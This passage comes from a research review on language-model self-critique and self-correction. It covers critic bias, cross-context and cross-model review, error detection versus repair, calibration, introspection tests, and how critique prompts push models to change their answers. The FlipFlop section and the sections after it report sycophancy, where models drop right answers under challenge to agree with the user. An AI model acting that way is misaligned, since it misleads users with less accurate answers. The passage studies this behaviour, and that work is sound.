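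The bias can grow this way even if the critic doesn't favor its own work. Suppose all eleven versions of a translation are equally good and the critic's scores are off by random, normally distributed amounts. The procedure keeps the version with the highest score, and that score will be too high by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. This selection can't explain the bias before the first revision, but that bias was measured only on the model's own translations, so it may include general leniency or a poor grasp of Yoruba. The experiment does show that a critic's rising scores aren't evidence of rising quality when the same scores decide which version is kept. Xu and colleagues found less bias in larger models and when accurate feedback came from outside.

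### A review in a new conversation

If the model's own turn makes it lenient, an easy remedy is to paste the answer into a new conversation and ask for a review there. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The material was 30 pieces of work in Korean, made up of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each. The model reviewed them in four ways, with three runs of each:

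| Review | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| New conversation, work only | 28.6 |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1 |
| New conversation, work and original request | 23.8 |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7 |

F1 combines the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error with the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. Song first reported that review in a new conversation beat all three alternatives, but had tested only the first run. In that run, the new conversation scored 37.2 percent and a single review in the same conversation scored 25.7 percent. In the second run, the new conversation scored lower, with 25.0 percent against 28.6 percent. The corrected analysis found no significant difference between the two over all usable runs (p = 0.26).

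After the correction, a review in a new conversation still did better than a second review in the old one, which mostly added false alarms. This comparison is also flawed because the reviews in new conversations were in English and those in the old conversation were in Korean. The program that matched findings to planted errors compared the wording of each finding with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have undercounted the errors that the English reviews found.

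Song excluded the third run of single reviews in the same conversation after finding 92 percent of its descriptions word for word in the script that had written the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's output. With that run included, reviews in a new conversation would have scored significantly higher. The remaining records for Claude's reviews contain no raw output either, and Song calls them unverified. Scores for the same method ranged from 23.7 to 37.2 percent between runs, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result doesn't contradict the gain that Khullar and colleagues measured with working tests and many more models, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

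### Adding a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) added reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and compared pairs of reviews. Two Claude reviews in new conversations together found 64 of the 150 planted errors (42.7 percent). One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 (56.7 percent), a significant improvement for the same number of calls.

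GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52.4 percent of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6 percent, but the difference was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker outside model, scored no higher on its own than Claude did when reviewing its own work. Every outside model beat Claude on the tutorials, but Claude did best on code.

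Moving Claude to a new conversation did little to change which errors it caught, while switching to another model changed them more. When Claude reviewed twice in new conversations, an average of 52 percent of the errors found by either review were found by both. The overlap was 60 percent when one of Claude's reviews took place in the original conversation, 46 percent when the other reviewer was GPT-5.4, and 37 percent when it was Gemini Flash. This suggests that self-critique was limited here mainly because the reviewer had the same knowledge as the writer, not because it was reviewing its own text. However, reviewers that find different numbers of errors will overlap less for that reason alone.

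Song lists further problems with the data. Fourteen calls to the outside models failed and were left out. The 56.7 percent comes from one of the better pairings of runs, and other mixed pairs found as few as 44.7 percent. The matching program could credit a finding for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and it counted real but unplanted defects as false alarms. GPT-5.4 also ran in a tool that could read files, and no record shows which folder it had access to, though none of its findings mentioned the answer files. Song repeated the comparison on published results from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of natural errors in model responses. There, replacing one of two same-model reviews with one by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of errors found by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no gain.

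## Whether the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

A critic that has the same gaps as the generator, or rates its own text too leniently, will misjudge some answers. Huang and colleagues consider this misjudgment the basic problem, whatever its cause.

Correcting an answer can draw on three separate abilities: detection (knowing that the answer is wrong), location (finding the step where it went wrong), and repair (producing a right answer). A bookkeeper who adds a column of even numbers and gets an odd total has detected an error but not located it. If she adds the column again and gets the right total, she has repaired the error, though she may never learn where it was.

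### Finding an error and fixing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these abilities separately. The researchers collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to problems from five tasks. For four tasks, at least three people checked each solution and marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program did most of the marking for the fifth task, which involves matching brackets. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer. In one example, PaLM 2 sorts four words alphabetically, drops "hypochlorite" from the list in the fourth step and puts it back in the fifth.

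The researchers then asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, but it was right only 52.9 percent of the time, even when asked about each step in turn. Asking about each step also made models much worse at recognising solutions without mistakes, probably because each extra judgment was another chance to flag a correct step as wrong.

To test whether PaLM 2 could repair its mistakes, Tyen and colleagues told it where the first one was. A program deleted that step and everything after it, had the model generate a different step at temperature 1, and let it finish the solution at temperature 0. For comparison, the researchers restarted solutions from a randomly chosen step.

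The table also includes newer results for OpenAI's o3 from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The location scores include correct reports that a solution has no mistake. GPT-4's scores come from asking it a single question about each solution as a whole.

| Task | GPT-4 locates the error (%) | o3 locates the error (%) | PaLM 2 repairs wrong answers, true location (%) | PaLM 2 repairs wrong answers, random location (%) |
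|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 64.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 43.9 | 20.4 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 |
| Matching brackets | 17.1 | 88.7 | 18.1 | 5.2 |

Telling PaLM 2 where its mistake was raised the rate at which it corrected wrong answers by a factor of 1.7 to 3.5, and Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But even with this information, PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected on every task. The corrections it did make are also weak evidence of a special ability to correct, because continuing from a correct opening takes the same skill as writing the first answer.

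Restarting from a real mistake in the reasoning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as happened with three of the 45 right answers on the shuffled-objects task. The researchers calculated that, at the rates seen on that task, restarting would raise a model's accuracy from 50 percent to 68.6 percent but lower it from 99 percent to 92.8 percent. A model that is usually right therefore needs a way to check whether its final answer is right, because correctly reporting a mistake in the reasoning can do more harm than good.

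The o3 results show that "LLMs cannot find reasoning errors" no longer holds as a general claim. But they don't show that o3 can find its own errors, because PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, and a strong model may easily spot an older model's mistakes.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, tested models on their own errors. Eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, wrote their reasoning as a series of steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the answer key showed the result was wrong, the model had to name the first step it couldn't justify. A program then cut the solution off before that step, and the model continued from there. The researchers also ran the procedure on the same solutions joined into continuous text, where the model had to quote the faulty passage. The models corrected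 34 percent more of their wrong solutions with separate steps than with continuous text.

The advantage seems to come from locating mistakes more accurately. With separate steps, the part that remained after the cut was free of errors in 36 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 67 percent for continuous text. Models were 2.7 times as likely to reach the right answer from an error-free opening as from one that still contained the mistake. Some of that difference may arise because a model probably locates its mistakes more often in problems it understands better. The reference locations are also approximate, because they came from three Claude models, which all agreed on only 68 percent of the solutions.

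Without the answer key, the models had to select which solutions to revise. Across all rounds, they flagged 75.7 percent of wrong solutions and left 74.9 percent of right ones alone. The procedure corrected 10.8 percent of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9 percent of the initially right ones wrong. By the break-even rule, revision at those rates raises a model's accuracy if it starts below about 73 percent and lowers it if it starts above that.

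The models also became worse at recognising right answers from one round to the next. The procedure itself causes some of this decline, because right answers that the model recognises leave the loop, and many of those left are ones it has already misjudged. Samanta and colleagues conclude that deciding whether an answer is right remains the bottleneck when the model works alone.

### Repair without detection

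Yin Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested three models on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The models that detected more of their errors did not tend to repair more of them, which suggests that detection is not the only obstacle to self-correction. The last three columns of the table cover only the answers each model got wrong.

| Model | First answers right (%) | Wrong answers | Errors detected (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Errors repaired with the model's own location hint (%) |
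|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0 | 30 | 56.7 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4 | 168 | 81.5 | 26.8 | 15.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4 | 148 | 10.1 | 29.1 | 12.8 |

Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its errors when asked whether its solutions were correct, but corrected 43 when asked to check its solution and correct any errors. It therefore corrected at least 28 errors that it had failed to detect. A model can correct an error it hasn't detected by solving the problem again.

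The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The detection prompt required the verdict before the explanation, the same order that kept critics of medical images from reasoning before they judged. Claude might have detected more than 10 percent of its errors if it could have worked through the solution first.

GPT-3.5's detection rate of 81.5 percent doesn't necessarily show good judgment, because the study tested detection only on wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100 percent. The study also didn't measure how often revision turned right answers into wrong ones, so the repair rates can't show whether revision would have raised overall accuracy.

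The location hints generated by the models themselves lowered the repair rates of GPT-3.5 and Claude by about half. True locations had helped PaLM 2, so a hint may be worse than none if it points to the wrong step. The paper states that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek repaired eight errors with hints and five without.

DeepSeek had the highest accuracy and the lowest repair rate without hints. Yin Li explains this with an *error depth hypothesis*, in which strong models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it, which checking the arithmetic won't fix. Weaker models make more calculation errors, which a second look can catch. Calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's mistakes, 37 percent of Claude's and 22 percent of DeepSeek's.

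The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and repaired five, so its true repair rate could be between 6 and 35 percent, which includes the rates measured for the other two models. Each model also classified its own errors, even though the same study found that models often fail to notice their errors. Claude made far fewer calculation errors than GPT-3.5 and repaired a slightly larger share of its mistakes, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

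Stronger models may still correct a smaller share of their errors. In the GSM8K results of Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo also corrected a smaller share than the weaker Llama3-8B. A simpler explanation than error depth is that a strong model gets most easy questions right the first time, so its errors are mostly on questions it would struggle with on any attempt.

### Calibration and discrimination

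A model can rate its confidence in each answer instead of judging it right or wrong. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that 70 percent of the answers given 70 percent confidence are correct. Its confidence discriminates if the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, even if the percentages are inaccurate.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first gives every answer 70 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC, the measure used earlier for ratings of code, is 0.5, which is no better than chance. The second gives its right answers 99 percent confidence and its wrong ones 98 percent. It is badly overconfident, but it has the highest possible AUROC, 1, because it gives every right answer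 more confidence than any wrong one.

The overconfident model is far more useful for choosing which answers to revise. A rule that revises every answer with confidence below 98.5 percent would select the 30 wrong answers and leave the 70 right ones unchanged. Any such rule applied to the calibrated model would revise either all the answers or none of them.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. For a true-or-false judgment, raising the temperature to 2.5 turns a confidence of 0.99 into 0.86 and one of 0.90 into 0.71. Every judgment becomes less extreme, but their order stays the same, so this kind of rescaling can't improve discrimination. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that this one adjustment largely fixed the calibration of models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback.

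The main experiments in "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can judge their own answers. A model answered a question and was then asked whether its answer was true or false. The probability it gave to "true" was used as its confidence. For the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a confidence above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size.

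Without worked examples in the prompt, the models' confidence in these judgments was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 percent. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were better at judging answers written by smaller models. Showing a model five of its own answers to the same question helped it judge one of them when the answers were short, but helped less with code and maths problems.

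Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.61 on a story-completion task. Training on a wider range of tasks, still without GSM8K, raised the GSM8K figure to 0.75. A model's ability to predict whether it will answer correctly in one subject may therefore not carry over to another.

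Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, reached a more pessimistic result with a different test. A model gave several answers to the same question at temperature 0.7 and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared its choice with an answer picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 experiments on maths, trivia, truthfulness and instruction following, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random one. On trivia, the base version of LLaMA-2 7B scored 20.2 percent when it chose the answer and 37.1 percent when the answer was picked at random.

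The models may have had some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, even though the gain wasn't significant. If all of a model's answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, choosing among them can't affect the score. The test becomes less sensitive as the number of such questions grows.

The two studies also measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues compared answers to different questions, so a model could do well by identifying which questions were hard. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so identifying hard questions didn't help. A model may correctly predict that it is unreliable on the dates of obscure treaties without being able to pick the right one of three dates. That prediction is enough to choose which answers to revise, but not what to change them to.

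### Revising only the doubtful answers

With a small change, the accuracy formula for revising every answer also covers selective revision. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong answers that the model sends for revision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of right answers that it sends. As before, a is the initial accuracy, r is the repair rate and d is the damage rate, but r and d now apply only to the answers sent for revision.

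Revision can now repair only the wrong answers that the model sends, and spoil only the right ones that it sends. Multiplying the gains in the earlier formula by TPR and the losses by FPR gives

gain = (1 − a) · TPR · r − a · FPR · d

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, use this formula to work out when a model should revise.

The table compares four ways of choosing which of a model's answers to 1,000 questions to revise. It assumes the model has an accuracy of 0.9, a repair rate of 0.3 and a damage rate of 0.05.

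| Answers sent for revision | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 30 | 45 | −1.5 |
| A random half | 15 | 22.5 | −0.75 |
| 60 percent of wrong ones and 10 percent of right ones | 18 | 4.5 | +1.35 |
| Only the wrong ones | 30 | 0 | +3.0 |

The same model loses accuracy if it revises everything and gains if it can pick out doubtful answers reasonably well. Rearranging the formula shows how well it must do this:

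TPR / FPR > a · d / ((1 − a) · r)

The right-hand side is 1.5 here, so revision improves accuracy only if the model revises wrong answers at more than 1.5 times the rate it revises right ones. In the third row, that ratio is 6. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones has a ratio of 1 at any threshold, so it loses accuracy unless it revises nothing.

The gain in the third row depends on the assumption that revision spoils 5 percent of the right answers it receives, the same rate as if the model revised everything. But right answers that a model flags as doubtful may be easier to spoil. If revision spoiled 20 percent of the 90 right answers in that row, it would spoil 18 right answers and repair 18 wrong ones, leaving no gain.

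If the damage rate is high, even a model that is good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones may gain almost nothing from revision. Chen and colleagues calculate an example with an accuracy of 0.74, a repair rate of 0.28 and a damage rate of 0.96. To improve its accuracy, the model must send wrong answers for revision at almost ten times the rate of right ones. With an AUROC of 0.80, it could do this only by revising very few answers, and its accuracy would rise by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

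They then looked for real cases where selective revision would help, in Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They counted only changes between two answers that the grading program could read, because many apparent gains came from answers it couldn't read before revision. The two smallest models often changed their answers, usually for the worse, and their confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough for selective revision to gain even one point. The larger models changed so few answers that perfect selection would have gained at most about 3.6 points over the better of revising everything and revising nothing.

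Only the 9-billion-parameter model on trivia had both useful confidence and enough to gain from revision. The researchers fixed a selection rule in advance and applied it to new trivia questions, where it gained half a point. Better confidence alone would not have made self-correction worthwhile for these models, because revision rarely produced a better answer.

A review prompt can also let the model decide which answers to change. In 2024, Li and colleagues proposed IoE prompting, in which the model is instructed to keep its answer if it is confident and update it otherwise. If the answer changes, the model gets a further prompt to check both answers and give the better one. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.9 to 77.1 percent after the review and to 78.5 percent after the final decision. The confidence instruction therefore accounts for at most 2.2 points of the 3.6-point gain.

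Chen and colleagues ran the same prompts on two newer models, with 400 GSM8K problems each, and found no gain. Qwen3.5-4B went from 81.8 to 81.5 percent and stayed there after the decision step. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 89.5 to 85.5 percent and recovered only to 88.2. When both answers were readable, revision changed each model's accuracy by at most half a point.

The failed replication shows that telling a model to keep confident answers isn't a reliable remedy, but not that the original result was wrong. OpenAI withdrew that version of GPT-3.5 in September 2024, so nobody can repeat the experiment on it. The newer models also had less room to improve. For revision to help, the repair rate must be about three times the damage rate at GPT-3.5's starting accuracy, and about 8.5 times at Qwen3.5-9B's.

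Difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones also can't fully explain why self-critique lowers accuracy. A model that can't tell them apart at all could still keep every answer and lose no accuracy. GPT-3.5 replaced at least half of its right answers on CommonSenseQA, so something else must have made it revise so many, such as a drop in confidence when the prompt challenged it.

### Whether confidence comes from inside the model

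A person often knows whether their answer was a guess, even though an observer may not be able to tell. Philosophers call this privileged access. If language models had it, each should be able to judge its own answers better than another model could.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity as it read a question and trained a simple classifier on that activity to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Then they tried to predict the same model's success from another model's activity. Over all the questions, predictions from the model's own activity were not consistently better.

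One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems, so signs that a question is hard for one usually apply to the other. Ashuach and colleagues therefore also tested the classifiers on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activity now had a small advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, but still had none in maths.

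This fits the idea that different models retrieve different facts from memory but have difficulty with much the same maths problems. However, the classifiers used only the model's activity while it read the question, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can recognise a mistake in a finished solution.

A signal in a model's internal activity also can't help self-critique unless the model can act on it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* showed that models can express useful confidence, but the models may infer it from the question and the answer, as an outsider would. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that appeared able to state the temperature at which it had written a sentence. But when asked for a "crazy" sentence, it generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, so it was judging the style of the text rather than drawing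 on an internal signal.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a similar doubt about two better-known tests. In one, researchers give a model examples with labels derived from its internal activity, and the model must predict the labels of new examples. Simple classifiers given only the input did as well as the models or better, so the models' success doesn't show that they can read their own activity.

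In the other test, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether the model notices an intervention. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activity alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that someone had altered their internal activity in these trials too. The models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart even when they had the option of saying that the prompt was responsible, so they may have noticed only that something was unusual.

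The researchers conclude that there is too little evidence to say that models can introspect, but they don't rule it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a wider range of experiments and calls the results mixed. In one experiment, models were asked whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's answers matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

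None of these introspection tests measured whether models can tell right answers from wrong ones, and a model doesn't need introspection to choose which answers to revise. It could choose well by judging how hard each question looks. But if it based its confidence only on the question, it would be equally confident in a right answer and a wrong answer to the same question, so it couldn't tell whether revising had improved its answer.

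## Critique prompts that push the model to change its answer

The review prompt may have caused GPT-3.5 to give up so many right answers on CommonSenseQA. Asking a model to find problems with an answer implies that there are problems, and a model trained to follow instructions will try to supply some.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 is asked where you can find a snake in tall grass and correctly chooses "field". When told to find problems with this answer, it points out that snakes also live in forests and near water, but still concludes that the answer is "field". The next prompt tells it to improve the answer based on the problems found, and it switches to "tropical forest", even though its critique gave it no reason to. When a more neutral prompt asks it to verify the answer, it keeps "field".

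### When a challenge is a reason to change

Sometimes a challenge is good evidence of a mistake. Let a be the probability that the first answer is right, and suppose the user challenges a fraction c_R of right answers and a fraction c_W of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a challenged answer is right is

P(right | challenge) = a · c_R / (a · c_R + (1 − a) · c_W)

Suppose the model is right 80 percent of the time, and a teacher who knows the subject challenges 20 percent of right answers and 90 percent of wrong ones. A challenged answer then has a 47 percent chance of being right. If the question has two possible answers, the model should switch. If it has five, the other four share the remaining 53 percent, so keeping the first answer may still be best.

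A self-critique loop sends the same request after every answer, so c_R and c_W both equal 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent. The request carries no information about whether the answer is correct, so any reason to change it has to come from rereading it.

The model has no information about how the user decides when to challenge an answer. In ordinary conversation, people rarely ask what is wrong with an answer they are happy with. A model trained on such conversations may therefore respond to an automatic critique prompt as if the user were unhappy with its answer.

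### Three wordings of the review prompt

Huang and colleagues compared three review prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, using 200 questions from each benchmark. The first told the model that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked it to report any serious problems. The second asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The third was "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." The last three columns of the table give accuracy after one and two rounds.

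| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | Report serious problems | Find problems if wrong | Verify and explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5, 36.5 | 46.5, 30.5 | 58.0, 41.5 |
| Llama-2, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5, 36.5 | 26.0, 37.0 | 24.0, 43.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0, 90.0 | 90.0, 90.0 | 91.0, 91.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5, 83.0 | 74.5, 81.0 | 81.5, 83.5 |

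The wording of the critique prompt clearly matters, but a wording that does little harm on one task can do a lot of harm on another. After one round on GSM8K, Llama-2 had 29 more right answers with the third prompt than with the first. On CommonSenseQA, however, the third prompt gave Llama-2 its worst first-round result, 24 percent, when guessing among the five options would give 20 percent.

GPT-4-Turbo lost 19 right answers on CommonSenseQA in its first round with the second prompt, then regained 13 in the next round. If it had found real faults in its first answers, it should not have returned to so many of them.

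### Challenges without a critique

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of a challenge on its own. In its FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a classification question, a simulated user challenges the answer, and the model confirms or changes it. The user challenges the answer whether it is right or wrong, so the challenge carries no information about correctness. The researchers ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five challenges, leaving out tasks on which a model had done little better than guessing.

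On average, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The loss depended heavily on the challenge:

| Challenge | Right answers changed (%) | Wrong answers changed (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4 | 30.6 | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8 | 36.4 | −8.1 |
| User claims a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9 | 57.8 | −17.9 |
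| User reports that a teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2 | 64.2 | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4 | 68.9 | −22.9 |

In the last three rows, the user expresses a definite doubt, and a model that treated that doubt as sincere would be right to lower its confidence. "Are you sure?" expresses much less doubt and is closer to a self-critique prompt, yet it still led to an eight-point drop.

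All ten models changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so they could partly distinguish weak answers from strong ones. As with selective revision, this wasn't enough for the changes to improve accuracy. GPT-4 began with an average accuracy of 88.4 percent and changed 10.4 percent of its right answers and 30.3 percent of its wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it lost about nine right ones and corrected at most three or four wrong ones.

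Laban and colleagues see this behavior as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to match what a user seems to believe even when that makes its answers less accurate. They cite a hypothesis by Sharma and colleagues (2023) that sycophancy comes partly from training on human approval. In this training, people compare responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, so if they tend to prefer agreement, it learns to agree. A review request appears in the user's turn, so the same habit could affect self-critique. But Laban and colleagues found the behavior in models trained with and without this method, so human approval is unlikely to be the only cause.

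They suggest another possible source, which fits the argument from Bayes' rule. Challenges may be rare in training data and mostly follow wrong answers, in which case a model would learn that a challenge means it has made a mistake. To test this, they trained the open model Mistral-7B on artificial conversations in which the model should keep its answer half the time and correct it the other half. The best version, trained on three tasks and 40 different challenges, lost 3.8 points of accuracy when challenged, compared with 9.5 before this training. On the hardest tasks and challenges, it still lost 12.9 points, down from 26.5.

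Two versions trained on a single task lost 17.3 and 19.4 points, more than the original model. They almost never apologised, while the original apologised in 61 percent of conversations. A model can therefore stop apologising and still change its answer under pressure.

### Too much confidence and too much weight on criticism

These results seem to conflict with *Self-Refine*, where ChatGPT approved nearly all of its own math solutions. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) shows how the same model can stick to its first answer in some cases and readily change it when criticized.

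Their main experiment asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to choose which of two latitudes was that of a given city. A second prompt then reported an answer supposedly from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50 and 100 percent. The researchers invented this other model, so they could make it agree with Gemma, disagree or give no answer. In half of the conditions, they also hid Gemma's first answer from it. They measured Gemma's confidence from the probabilities of the two options, after a calibration step.

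When Gemma was shown its first answer and given no advice, it never changed that answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high on average. When the answer was hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right.

Bayes' rule gives the correct response to advice. An adviser with accuracy q who disagrees is a challenger with c_R = 1 − q and c_W = q, so a model with confidence p in its first choice should lower it to

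p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q)

This is below one half only when q is greater than p. In other words, the model should switch only if the adviser is more reliable than its own confidence in its answer. Gemma gave in much more easily. With its answer hidden, it switched more than half of the time at any confidence below the level in the last column:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser (%) | Should switch below a confidence of | Mostly switched below a confidence of |
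|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An adviser with 50 percent accuracy on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma treated it as though it were right about 77 percent of the time. Across all adviser accuracies, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only about 1.1 times as much as it should have.

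When Gemma could see its own answer, it switched in 39 percent of the cases where it received opposing advice, compared with 85 percent when the answer was hidden. With the answer visible, the two biases partly cancelled, and Gemma's final confidence in its first choice was slightly too high. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

A self-critique loop also shows the model its first answer. If the critique is favorable, these results suggest that the model will be too reluctant to change the answer, as ChatGPT seems to have been in *Self-Refine*. If the critique is unfavorable, the model may give it too much weight. However, Kumaran and colleagues attributed the advice to another model, so they did not test whether a model's own criticism has the same effect.

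### How a prompt pulls on the answer

In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the prompt's effect inside the model as well as in its answers. They asked the 3,270 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ's evaluation set and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

| Model | First answer (%) | Second answer (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) |
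|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 40.7 |
| o1-mini | 78.3 | 74.1 | 15.6 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.4 | 50.1 | 58.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 52.8 | 26.5 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 28.5 | 59.8 |

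The rates for Llama 3.1 are strong evidence that the prompt pushes the model to change its answer. Its second answer was right 41 percent of the time after a right first answer and 68 percent of the time after a wrong one. If the model had answered each question afresh, it should have done better on the questions it got right the first time. Instead, it tended to switch its answer whether the first one was right or wrong. Its high repair rate therefore isn't evidence of good judgment, since switching always corrects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

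Models also kept changing their answers when the researchers repeated the challenge. In ten-round conversations, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81.3 percent of the questions.

**Wavering between layers.** A language model processes text in a series of layers. Zhang and colleagues used a method called the tuned lens, which translates the internal state after each layer into scores for the next token:

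scores = W · LayerNorm(A h + b)

Here h is the internal state after the layer, LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into token scores. A and b define a translation fitted separately for each layer. Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's shows which one scores higher at that layer. In three Llama models, the higher-scoring answer changed an average of 14.1 percent of the time during revision, compared with 8.3 percent during the first answer.

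Zhang and colleagues also compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong" using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. In Llama 3 8B, the internal scores under these two prompts had an average divergence of 0.0186, while the divergence between "Are you sure?" and the first answer was 0.1074. They conclude that asking the model whether it is sure may have much the same effect as telling it that it is wrong.

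This comparison lacks a control. Both prompts follow an earlier answer and end with the same instruction to think and answer again, which could make the internal states similar regardless of how each prompt begins. The same two prompts had quite different effects on other models. GPT-4o changed 11.3 percent of its right answers when asked if it was sure and 5.3 percent when told it was wrong, while o1-preview changed 13.2 percent when asked and 24.3 percent when told.

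**The question against the prompt.** To see which part of the conversation an answer depended on, the researchers removed one part at a time and measured the change in the answer's probability. For an answer y, a conversation x and a part s, the pull of s is

log p(y | x) − log p(y | x without s)

The pull of one part of the input on an answer y is the log of y's probability with that part minus the log of its probability without it. (The paper subtracts in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.) If y has a probability of 0.8 with the part and 0.2 without it, the pull is log 4, or about 1.39. When models abandoned a right answer, the request to answer again most often had the strongest pull. When they kept a right answer, the original question had more pull, and the model's first answer never had the strongest pull.

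Part of this result is close to true by definition, because if a model changes its answer in response to the request, removing the request will make the new answer less likely. A better test is to change the conversation and see whether the model behaves differently. Zhang and colleagues suspected that models pay too much attention to the end of a prompt, so they repeated the original question after "Are you sure? Think and answer again."

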